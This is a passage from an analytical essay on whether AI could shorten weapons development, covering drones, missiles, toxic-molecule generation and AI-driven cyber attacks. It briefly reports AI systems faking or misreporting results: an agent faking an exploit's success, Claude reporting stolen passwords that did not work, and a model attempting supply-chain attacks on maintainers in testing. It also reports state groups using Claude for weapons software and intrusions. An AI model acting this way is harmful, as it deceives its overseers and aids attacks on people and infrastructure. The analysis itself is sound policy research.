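| Small freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
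| Defence researcher in China | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions of the program, one with targets in Taiwan |
| Supplier to China's defence industry | A system to intercept torpedoes | A proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software |

Only the Yemeni rocket clearly counts as a tested weapon, since the Russian team's public record only covers electronics on the bench. None of the four is known to have been deployed. The last case shows that AI can also help with documents, a benefit that discussions of automated science tend to overlook. The supplier had Claude criticise the proposal as a hostile expert would and then help improve it, over many drafts. Weapons programmes produce large quantities of specifications and compliance documents, and a state could save considerable time on these without any scientific discovery.

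Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, reads the Yemeni case as a sign that AI spreads expertise to people who lacked it. A commenter on his site objected that the software was at the level of a second-year undergraduate project and that anyone could find similar code for free. Anthropic reported that the groups already had expertise in their weapons and access to the hardware, which partly supports the objection. Claude seems to have saved the groups engineering time more than it gave them knowledge they could not have obtained otherwise. This can still be a large gain for a small organisation under sanctions with few programmers to hire.

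For developing ordinary engineering software, access to a good model probably matters more than owning a data centre. In this case, a few paying customers used capable models on machines they did not own, and the models were not Anthropic's best. A state with hundreds of thousands of chips would have a bigger advantage in work that needs very many simulations or attempts. It could also refuse to let rivals use its models, although a group can keep some of what it gained after losing access, as the simulation tools in Yemen show.

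Four cases from one company can't show how common this is. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, cannot see how people use other companies' models or models they run themselves, and has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. The report is strong evidence that armed groups and weapons engineers try to use frontier models, but it does not measure how much sooner any of them will have a weapon.

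### Claims about Chinese weapons design

Some reports suggest that AI has sharply cut the time Chinese institutes need to develop weapons, in some cases from years to months. One of the boldest headlines appeared in the South China Morning Post in May 2026, on an article based on research into bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly inside a machine. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development speed* summarises the article and the research.

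Researchers at Chongqing University built a system called ChatBearing, which combines a language model with engineering programs and a database of thousands of bearings. It calculates the loads, chooses a suitable bearing and predicts how long it will last. The researchers tested it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on electric vehicle drivetrains. Design time fell from several hours to less than three minutes, and the bearings weighed less in total. The paper appeared in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese journal of defence engineering, which helps explain why the study has been linked to weapons.

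Tanks, missiles and drones all need bearings, so the result has military uses. But making one step much faster can have little effect on a whole project. If a step takes up a fraction *f* of the time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose ChatBearing cuts a three-hour job to three minutes, so that *s* is 60. If such jobs take up 5 per cent of the time needed to develop a helicopter gearbox, the project goes only about 5 per cent faster. To cut a two-year project to three months, AI would have to make steps that take up 89 per cent of the time go 60 times faster. Software can't do that while engineers are waiting for a prototype to wear out on a test stand.

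The same newspaper had reported in 2023 that ship designers in Wuhan used AI to lay out a warship's electrical systems in a day, a job they said would otherwise have taken almost a year. This was closer to designing a whole weapon, and if the comparison is fair, the tool is very useful for a shipyard. But the electrical layout is one part of a ship's design, and the designers chose both the task and the human baseline. The story did not identify a ship that entered service sooner because of the method.

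Chinese military purchasing may explain some of the claims that AI can help develop weapons in months. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines requests for AI systems that the Chinese armed forces have published. Most have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. A prototype delivered in four months is not a finished weapon, though a newspaper could easily describe it as one. The short contracts do let the armed forces try many ideas and drop the bad ones cheaply.

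Secrecy makes it hard to judge what happens inside the weapons institutes. Experts told Euronews that the extent of China's military AI remains unclear despite public displays of drones and robot dogs (Desmarais, 2026). China's classified defence networks are cut off from the internet, and UDLAP Observatorio Global reports that language models mostly can't yet be used on them, so many experiments stay in less sensitive research. Anthropic's investigation found that the researcher who wrote the air-defence software got around this by using Claude outside the classified system while also running a separate model on an internal network.

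On this evidence, Chinese engineers have demonstrated faster design of components, but their development of whole weapons in months has been announced without being demonstrated. The United States has gone further in public. Its laboratories have installed a frontier model on classified computers and flown what it helped design. China might have done the same in secret.

### Toxic molecules in six hours

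A much smaller experiment had already shown how quickly AI could propose harmful molecules. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, reported that they had taken a model they used to search for medicines and made it look for molecules it predicted would be toxic, which it normally avoided. The model generated about 40,000 of these molecules in less than six hours.

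The company had prepared the experiment for a Swiss conference on new technology and chemical and biological weapons. Some of the molecules the model proposed were known chemical weapons that were not in its training data, so its predictions had some validity. But nobody made or tested the molecules, so the experiment could not show how many of the unfamiliar ones were as poisonous as predicted or would be stable if made. The experiment counts as "announced" at most, since the researchers were not trying to build a weapon.

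The experiment did not need a frontier model or a large data centre, and a state with far more compute could have produced a longer list. But as with GNoME's predicted materials, a chemist would still have had to test each promising candidate in a laboratory.

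## From a design to weapons in service

The 43 large American weapons programmes that have reached service took an average of 11 years to do so, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Another 17 still under way are expected to take more than 12. These are the most expensive projects of a peacetime bureaucracy, so a state with an urgent need could probably move faster. But most of the evidence that AI speeds up weapons development concerns design, which takes up only part of those years.

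### Four stages

Engineers decide what to build in the design stage and find out whether the hardware works in testing. Production means setting up a factory line, buying parts and making enough weapons to make a military difference. In the last stage, training and adoption, crews learn to use the weapon and commanders work out how to fight with it. The third premise, that redirected compute yields usable weapons much sooner, holds only if the four stages together are quick.

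The Army's Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile with a range of 1,725 miles, illustrates how the time divides up. The Army signed the main contracts in August 2019. By then, the Army and Sandia had already developed an earlier version of the glider that carries the warhead to its target. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) describes the tests that followed. In October 2021 a booster failed before it could release the glider. A test of the whole missile failed in June 2022, and pre-launch checks stopped two more attempts in 2023. The first successful end-to-end flight was in June 2024. In November 2026 the general in charge of Army munitions said the first battery, a unit with four launchers and up to eight missiles, was "fully fielded", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

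So the Army needed about 26 months to get from the contracts to the first failed launch, 32 more to achieve a successful flight, and another 29 to put a battery into service. This division into stages is rough because they overlapped. For example, a glider had already flown on a different booster in 2020, and the Army and Navy had started making missiles before they had one that worked. GAO reports that they then paused production until a test succeeded, and that the stops and starts made it hard for the contractor to keep experienced staff in the same jobs.

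### What faster design is worth

The formula used earlier for bearings, 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*), also gives the overall speedup for a weapons programme if *f* is the share of the time spent on design and *s* is how many times faster AI makes design work. Suppose a ten-year programme spends three years on design, three on testing, three on production and one on training.

| What AI speeds up | Length of the programme | Overall speed-up |
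|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 months | 1 |
| Design, ten times | 88 months | 1.37 |
| Design, until it takes no time at all | 84 months | 1.43 |
| Design ten times, testing twice | 70 months | 1.7 |
| Design ten times, testing and production twice | 52 months | 2.3 |
| Design ten times, everything else three times | 32 months | 3.8 |

Once design is ten times faster, speeding it up further would save less than four months. A state would save much more by halving the time it spends on tests.

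By the same formula, a programme can go seven times faster only if AI shortens at least six-sevenths (86 per cent) of the original work, even if it does that part instantly. The average American programme would then have only 19 months for the work AI couldn't speed up. Dark Eagle took 29 months to get from a successful flight to a battery in service, which alone would have limited its speed-up to a factor of three. The sevenfold figure for Aires Tide is easier to believe because that project had no production line to set up and no crews to train.

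The formula somewhat understates how much AI could speed up a programme, because it treats the other stages as fixed. Better designs would also fail fewer tests. If Dark Eagle's design had taken no time and its tests nine months instead of 32, the whole programme would have taken 38 months instead of 87, making it 2.3 times faster. Most of the extra gain would have come from avoiding failures.

### Can AI shorten the other stages?

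Simulation could replace some tests. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon, made nine test flights between October 2024 and January 2026. According to GAO, it had 27 more to make before the next phase of testing in September 2027, which would mean flying more than twice as often as before. If simulation could replace half of those flights, the old pace would almost be enough. But one of the programme's actual problems was that the old aircraft it needed for the tests were often not ready to fly, and simulation could not have fixed that.

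Engineers also need flight tests to check whether the simulation is right. According to the Congressional Budget Office, as cited by the Congressional Research Service, hypersonic missiles need extensive flight tests because designers have to learn how materials and electronics behave at up to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Once they have that data, they can skip some later tests. Simulation should therefore save more time on the fifth version of a missile than on the first, which needs the most flight testing.

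A government can also overlap the stages. The Army began giving units early versions of its Precision Strike Missile in September 2023, almost two years before the programme formally entered production. The Navy began producing a new anti-radar missile before it had shown that the missile worked, but it then found software and hardware problems in tests, and first deliveries slipped from late 2023 to mid-2026. Overlapping the stages saves time only if the design is nearly right, so better designs from AI would make it less risky.

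3D printing and robots could speed up production, but a weapon can't be finished until its slowest part is ready. The maker of the Navy's newest destroyer radar improved its factory using a detailed computer model of the production line, and it now builds radars faster than shipyards build the destroyers that will carry them. In its 2026 assessment, GAO counted eight finished radars and part of a ninth in storage, which costs $1.6 million a year. Some of the destroyers were up to 55 months late, partly because the yards couldn't hire enough workers at the wages they paid. Robots might eventually do that work, as Aschenbrenner expects, but someone would have to build them first, and no shipyard has demonstrated that they can do it.

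Missile stocks are even clearer evidence that production can be the limit. The United States used about half of its Patriot interceptors in the 2026 war with Iran, according to the defence analyst Scharre (2026), who expects replacing them to take years. The Patriot already has a working design, so faster design work would not help to build more interceptors.

The most promising way for AI to shorten production is to design weapons that are easier to make. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while the much simpler Merops, which shoots down drones, costs about $15,000. AI could search for designs that use parts factories already make in quantity and check each design against what suppliers have in stock. But the military would have to accept less capable weapons. A Merops can't stop a ballistic missile, and a weapon built cheaply from ordinary parts can't fly 1,725 miles at hypersonic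 speed.

Software updates require no manufacturing. An air force can improve thousands of missiles or drones it already owns if their sensors and processors can support the new code. Faulty or late software also delays weapons whose hardware is ready. The StormBreaker, a guided bomb, reached service on one Navy fighter in January 2026 but is two years late on the F-35, and GAO reports that problems with the F-35's own software may delay it another two years. AI agents are already good at programming, so a state could expect the quickest results from redirecting compute to weapons software.

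### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that armed forces can develop weapons in weeks. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, by its officials' count, and by June 2026 it was producing four million a year, according to Scharre. The US Army was acquiring 50,000. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes how Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme, gets commercial technology into combat within weeks. Developers work close to the units that use their drones and update the software while the fighting continues. By early 2025 Ukrainian forces were using the Bumblebee, a drone that can steer itself through the last part of an attack, and by that spring it had made more than 1,000 combat flights. Russian engineers also change their Lancet attack drones within weeks when crews report a problem.

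These cycles are short mainly because Ukraine is building small drones and can verify changes to them quickly and cheaply. Most of the drones use parts from the hobby market, so the factories already existed, many of them in China. A crew can test a change against a real target the same day, and a drone that fails costs a few hundred dollars and has no pilot aboard.

AI is only partly responsible, since most of the drones fly under human control. But faster design speeds up the whole cycle more when the other stages are already quick. If a modification takes four weeks to design and two to test and deliver, designing it ten times faster makes the whole cycle 2.5 times faster, compared with 1.37 times for the ten-year programme.

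Ruzic argues that other countries can copy parts of this system, such as putting engineers alongside military units, but can't reproduce all of it in peacetime, because people accept its risks only when their country's survival is at stake. A state that redirects compute to gain a lead before a war also has no enemy to test its weapons against. It can simulate jamming, but it won't know how its rival's jammers behave until the fighting starts.

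Countries at peace can still increase production quickly when governments place large orders. A British minister reported that Britain's drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. The American record is mixed. In 2007 the defence secretary prioritised armoured vehicles that protect troops from roadside bombs, and the United States fielded 10,000 of them in about 18 months. But a 2023 Pentagon effort to quickly field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons produced only hundreds, according to Scharre. The Pentagon has since committed more than $1 billion to buying 340,000 drones by 2027, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028, but Scharre points out that the United States barely has an industry to make them.

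### Training and adoption

A finished weapon has little value if soldiers can't or won't use it. Danzig claims that assimilation limits military AI more than the technology does. This is hard to prove, but several recent failures support it. The Army bought almost 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that it is not issuing, partly because soldiers found them less useful than their old equipment. GAO notes that after three attempts over eight years, the programme has not delivered a headset ready for operations. Air Force crews needed the new MH-139A helicopter, but too few were available for retraining pilots, which helped delay its entry into service by at least 14 months.

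Better AI might have predicted the soldiers' complaints about the headset, and it could write manuals and run training simulators. But it can't easily settle disputes over who controls a new weapon. Scharre gives the example of Britain, which pioneered aircraft carriers but put its air force in charge of naval aircraft, and fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War.

The Pentagon is trying to solve this problem for drones. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The planners' first tasks are to tell the services to create careers in robotics, ask Congress for purchasing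 powers and, by 7 January, nominate a commander. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

The command is still a plan, but its timetable supports Danzig's view. Even with the defence secretary's backing, the Pentagon expects to spend a year setting up the organisation that will decide how to use the drones. A large cluster could work through a huge number of drone designs in that time. The new headquarters could also repeat Britain's mistake by taking drones away from the units that need them. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will create its own component of the command, which may reduce that risk.

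### Which weapons could arrive quickly

Programmes that start from proven technology are usually faster. The Army's Mid-Range Capability, a ground launcher for missiles the Navy already had, reached its first unit in September 2023, about three years after the main contract. But reusing a design doesn't guarantee speed. The Navy based its Constellation frigate on a European ship and changed the design so much that, after years of delays, it cut the order from 20 ships to two in November 2025.

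The times in this table are rough estimates based on such cases. They assume a rich state with capable AI and strong political support, but no fully automated factories.

| Kind of weapon | What would set the pace | Time until forces could use it |
|---|---|---|
| New software for existing drones and missiles | Checks on the real weapon | Weeks to months |
| Small drones made from commercial parts | Factories and trained crews | Months for the first few thousand, one to two years for hundreds of thousands |
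| Existing missiles on new launchers | Integration and training | Two to three years |
| New long-range missiles | Flight tests and production | Three to six years |
| New nuclear warheads | Certification and specialised factories | Three to five years if NNSA meets its target, otherwise about ten |
| Submarines, large warships and missile silos | Construction | Ten years or more |

A state that redirected compute today could therefore have much better drones within two years, and those could decide a battle on land or near a coast. Disarming a nuclear power would take different weapons. The missile interceptors Aschenbrenner imagines would need new factories on a huge scale, and sensors to find submarines might have to cover much of an ocean floor. The third premise is likely to hold for drones and software, but probably not for most of the hardware needed to overcome a nuclear deterrent.

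## Cyber weapons

Redirected compute should produce cyber weapons sooner than any other kind of weapon, because they need no factory. By December 2026, AI agents could already do much of the work of developing them. How long a cyber weapon stays useful is less clear, because rivals with similar models can find and fix the same weaknesses.

### Why results come quickly

A cyber weapon can go through the four stages in days, while a missile takes about ten years. Engineers who want to attack a common operating system can install a copy in their own laboratory and test an attack hundreds of times a day. If the attack works, they can copy it for free, and they may also use it themselves.

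Wrong answers are also hard to pass off as right ones, which is a condition of the Los Alamos argument. An attack program either takes control of the test machine or fails to. An agent may fake a success, but rerunning the program on a clean machine exposes this. Quick results also help the agent, because it can see what went wrong and try something else. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work and barely helps where feedback is late or missing, according to The Decoder. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

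This speed depends on having a copy of the target's software. Anyone can buy the operating systems that hospitals and banks use, but countries rarely sell their rivals the software that runs their air defences. A state has to steal that software or guess how it works, so its fastest results will probably be against civilian targets.

### The steps of an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the owner never intended. If its developers don't know about it, security specialists call it a zero-day, because the developers have had no days to fix it. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. An attacker usually needs several exploits, some stolen passwords and a lot of patience to get from the edge of a network to the part they want to reach.

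| Step | What it takes | What AI had shown by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Reading huge amounts of code for rare mistakes | About as good as the best human researchers |
| Build an exploit | Turning the flaw into a dependable way in | Often succeeds, with large gains during 2026 |
| Move through the network | Linking dozens of smaller steps | Took over a well-secured test network with no human help |
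| Stay unnoticed | Avoiding security software and the people who watch it | Succeeds about half the time in one company's tests |
| Cause the intended damage | Knowing how the target's equipment and staff work | Some success against simulated industrial equipment |

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model to secure their own software. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's skill at finding flaws worried Anthropic less than its ability to turn them into exploits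 and combine those into a complete attack.

Some security specialists suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities had been exaggerated, so Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, so the results are good evidence of a jump in that ability.

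The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. No good benchmark existed, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations reported. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Glasswing also paid for far more searching than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would do on the ordinary software that most organisations run. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage at this step is that fewer of its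 reports are wrong, partly because it can prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it. Fewer wrong reports save experts a great deal of time.

If other developers had kept to the old trend, a state with sole use of Mythos Preview in April would have had a lead of about seven months. Other developers slightly beat that trend. By the autumn, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed in its "Critical" category for cyber risk. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model got a perfect score on one of the hardest exploit benchmarks.

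### Attacks on simulated networks

Benchmarks mostly test one step at a time. AISI also uses simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network was weakly defended, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

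A later version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. Models had to take control of the network's research section. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

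Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes out of 12 would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78 per cent. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 per run, so the five hours in Constantin's headline can't be typical. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

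These results are impressive, but AISI made the models' job easier in several ways. It switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's important protections. Security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. Zorz also describes a mistake in the network's set-up that let the models skip part of the intended route. A real company would have more defenders, but also careless users and old machines, which AISI left out.

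The missing defenders matter a great deal, because in a test a failed attempt costs only money. Suppose each attempt on a real network has a chance *p* of success, and each failure has a chance *d* of alerting defenders who then lock the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker eventually gets in is

*p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

If *p* is 30 per cent, as for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, an undetected attacker will eventually get in. If *d* is 20 per cent, the chance of getting in falls to 68 per cent, and if *d* is 50 per cent, it falls to 46 per cent. Models have improved much less at staying hidden than at breaking in. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of evasion tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51 per cent. It also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets.

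### What more compute buys

AISI found that each time it doubled the computing a model could use per attempt, measured in tokens, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* extends this finding to whole attacks. All seven models tested, released between August 2024 and February 2026, got further with more tokens, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest budgets AISI tried.

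Suppose a model succeeds at a hard task 20 per cent of the time with 10 million tokens, and each doubling adds six points. It then needs about 100 million tokens to reach 40 per cent and a billion to reach 60. Each further 20 points takes ten times as many tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens, so a billion would cost $2,300 and ten billion $23,000. A state would readily pay either amount for access to a rival's defence ministry.

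A state can attack a single network without a large data centre, but it needs one to attack thousands at once or to search most of the world's widely used software for flaws. This search is easy to divide among AI agents, since one can read a browser's code while another reads an operating system's.

Better models may still matter more than extra chips. AISI estimates how long a person would need for the longest cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of every eight months. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy even with a generous budget, but the next generation succeeded for a few hundred dollars.

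### What states have done with it

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the clearest public case of a state using AI agents to carry out cyberattacks. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People picked the targets and made four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as which data to steal.

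The group mostly used hacking tools that anyone can download, so the AI gave it speed and labour rather than new methods. Claude's reports also included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work, and the operators had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for how much of the work Claude did, and some outside researchers complained that it published no technical traces they could use to confirm its account. But if the account is roughly right, a state-linked group already found AI agents worth using in 2025, with a model much weaker than Mythos.

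American agencies have also used these models, though most of the public information comes from the press. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, used Mythos for offensive operations with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier. The agency's tests reportedly found several vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026).

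DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on 24 June that parts of the NSA could no longer use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. A week earlier, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that CISA, which protects civilian government networks, had only just gained full access to Mythos Preview and had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use it. By August, a senior NSA official wanted access to every company's models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

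If these reports are accurate, the NSA gained an offensive tool from a company's model and a handful of the company's engineers, then lost part of it because of a political decision. Nothing public suggests that the government had to move a data centre to this work. The first premise, about taking command of compute, may therefore matter less for cyber weapons than for other weapons, at least until a state wants to search for flaws on a very large scale.

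### The case for attack

A defender has to close every way into a network because an attacker needs only one. If a company has 1,000 machines and each has a 99.5 per cent chance of being up to date, the chance that all of them are up to date is less than 1 per cent. One outdated machine rarely gives an attacker the whole network, but it gives the attacker a place to start, and an AI agent can look for it at any hour.

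Fixing software flaws is slow for reasons that AI doesn't remove. A hospital can't restart its equipment whenever a new fix arrives, and some machines are so old that nobody writes fixes for them. Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so anyone who installs it late is in more danger than before it was published. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that even state-backed hackers often get in through flaws for which the victims had not installed an available fix.

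*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises a subtler argument from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success when its exploit works. A defender's agent often has no such signal, and it works on systems that people depend on. If it wrongly blocks a connection, it can shut down the business it is meant to protect. Somebody therefore has to approve its actions, and defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". This is the earlier argument about the difficulty of verification, except that here verification is harder for the defenders.

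In September 2026 observers had not yet seen attacks rise to match the record number of fixes. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models and exploited no new kinds of weakness. Much of the early damage may therefore come from criminals doing familiar things faster, and a government can learn little from it about what a well-funded intelligence agency could do.

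### The case for defence

Defenders can find flaws with the same search that attackers use, and can fix each flaw for every user at once. Developers can also search their code before they release it, when attackers have not yet seen it. The developers of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The British government expanded a four-week trial of AI on its own networks and found hundreds of potential problems.

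The NCSC concludes that "the structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the network and can watch it closely and change it. This is largely consistent with the view of Chismon, who works there, because he describes what defenders can safely automate now, while the agency describes what they could do if they invested and organised themselves well. Martin reports that Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents. Until such systems work, attackers probably have the advantage over badly run organisations.

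The best long-term hope for defence is to prove that software lacks certain flaws. In formal verification, a programmer states a property, such as that no input can make a program write to the wrong part of memory, and writes a mathematical proof that a computer checks. This used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, a small and very secure operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that programmers build into larger programs. Anthropic worked with Theorem, and in some cases Claude had to fix bugs before a proof was possible. Unlike an ordinary search for flaws, a proof also rules out flaws nobody has thought of. Proofs suit AI well because they are easy to check.

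A proof covers only the property it states. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or many other kinds of error. Proofs about a library also don't protect a company from an employee who gives away a password. The 123 libraries are a tiny part of the code that a modern country runs on, much of which is old and badly documented. The project is strong evidence that AI has made verification much cheaper, but protecting most of the systems an enemy might attack will take years.

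### Why secret flaws lose value

A state that finds a flaw in common software must either report it, so that a fix protects its own hospitals and its rival's, or keep it for a future attack and leave both exposed. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but North Korean hackers still used the exploit to disrupt British hospitals in May. In June, Russian hackers used it in an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and cost companies billions of dollars.

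Software flaws can also lose their value without being leaked. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about people, such as what ministers said in a meeting, from secrets about how the world works. For example, the British intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but academics discovered it independently a few years later. Software flaws are also secrets about how the world works, and Pruet and colleagues note that a good enough AI could uncover such secrets without stealing anything.

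Before modern AI, a stock of secret flaws shrank slowly. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such a stock each year. The table shows what would happen if outsiders searched faster. The second row uses the increase in serious vulnerabilities that Epoch AI counted for May 2026, and roughly assumes that a state's secret flaws are found and disclosed at the same rate as any others.

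| How fast outsiders find the flaws | Share still secret after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2017 estimate | 94% | 75% |
| 3.6 times as fast | 81% | 35% |
| 10 times as fast | 56% | 5% |
| 50 times as fast | 5% | Almost none |

A state can keep finding new flaws to replace the ones it loses. If it finds *F* flaws a year and outsiders remove a fraction *h* of its stock each year, the stock settles at about *F*/*h*. If outsiders remove flaws at RAND's rate, a state that finds 20 a year ends up with about 340. If AI then lets it find 200 a year while outsiders find flaws no faster than before, it will have about 440 after seven months. Once outsiders also search ten times as fast, the stock drifts back to 340, and the state has to replace more than half of it every year. In this example, the main benefit of a seven-month lead is about 100 extra flaws, which the state will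 lose if it doesn't use them soon.

The lead may be short. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October matched one that Anthropic had released in June. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. That is a real advantage against a particular network, but a government can't count on keeping it. A large rival with its own data centres may also be closer behind than the open models are.

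Access to a network tends to last longer than an exploit, because an attacker who is already inside can often stay after the owner fixes the original flaw. American agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. The group did this largely without AI. A state with a short lead would therefore do best to use it to get quietly into as many networks as possible rather than to stockpile exploits. Defenders could use AI to hunt for such intruders, and models' mediocre results at evasion suggest that they would find some.

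### What cyber attacks can do in a war

Cyber attacks have disrupted countries but have not defeated one. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, switched the equipment by hand and restored power within six hours. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian army used. The attack hurt Ukrainian communications in the first hours, when they mattered most, but Russian troops still failed to take Kyiv.

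Software can also do physical damage. Stuxnet, which journalists and researchers have attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the machines and probably tested it on copies. Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. An AI model could have written the code faster, but it could not have worked out from public sources exactly how Iran had arranged its equipment.

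AI could greatly increase the scale of cyber attacks. Past attackers hit one power company or one satellite network at a time, so the victim's best engineers could all work on the repair. An attacker with thousands of AI agents could hit hundreds of companies on the same day, and there would be too few engineers to repair them all at once. Such an attack might keep the power off for weeks in some places, and a country might struggle to move troops or supplies. No state has tried this, so nobody knows how well the agents would do against live defenders or how quickly people would find workarounds.

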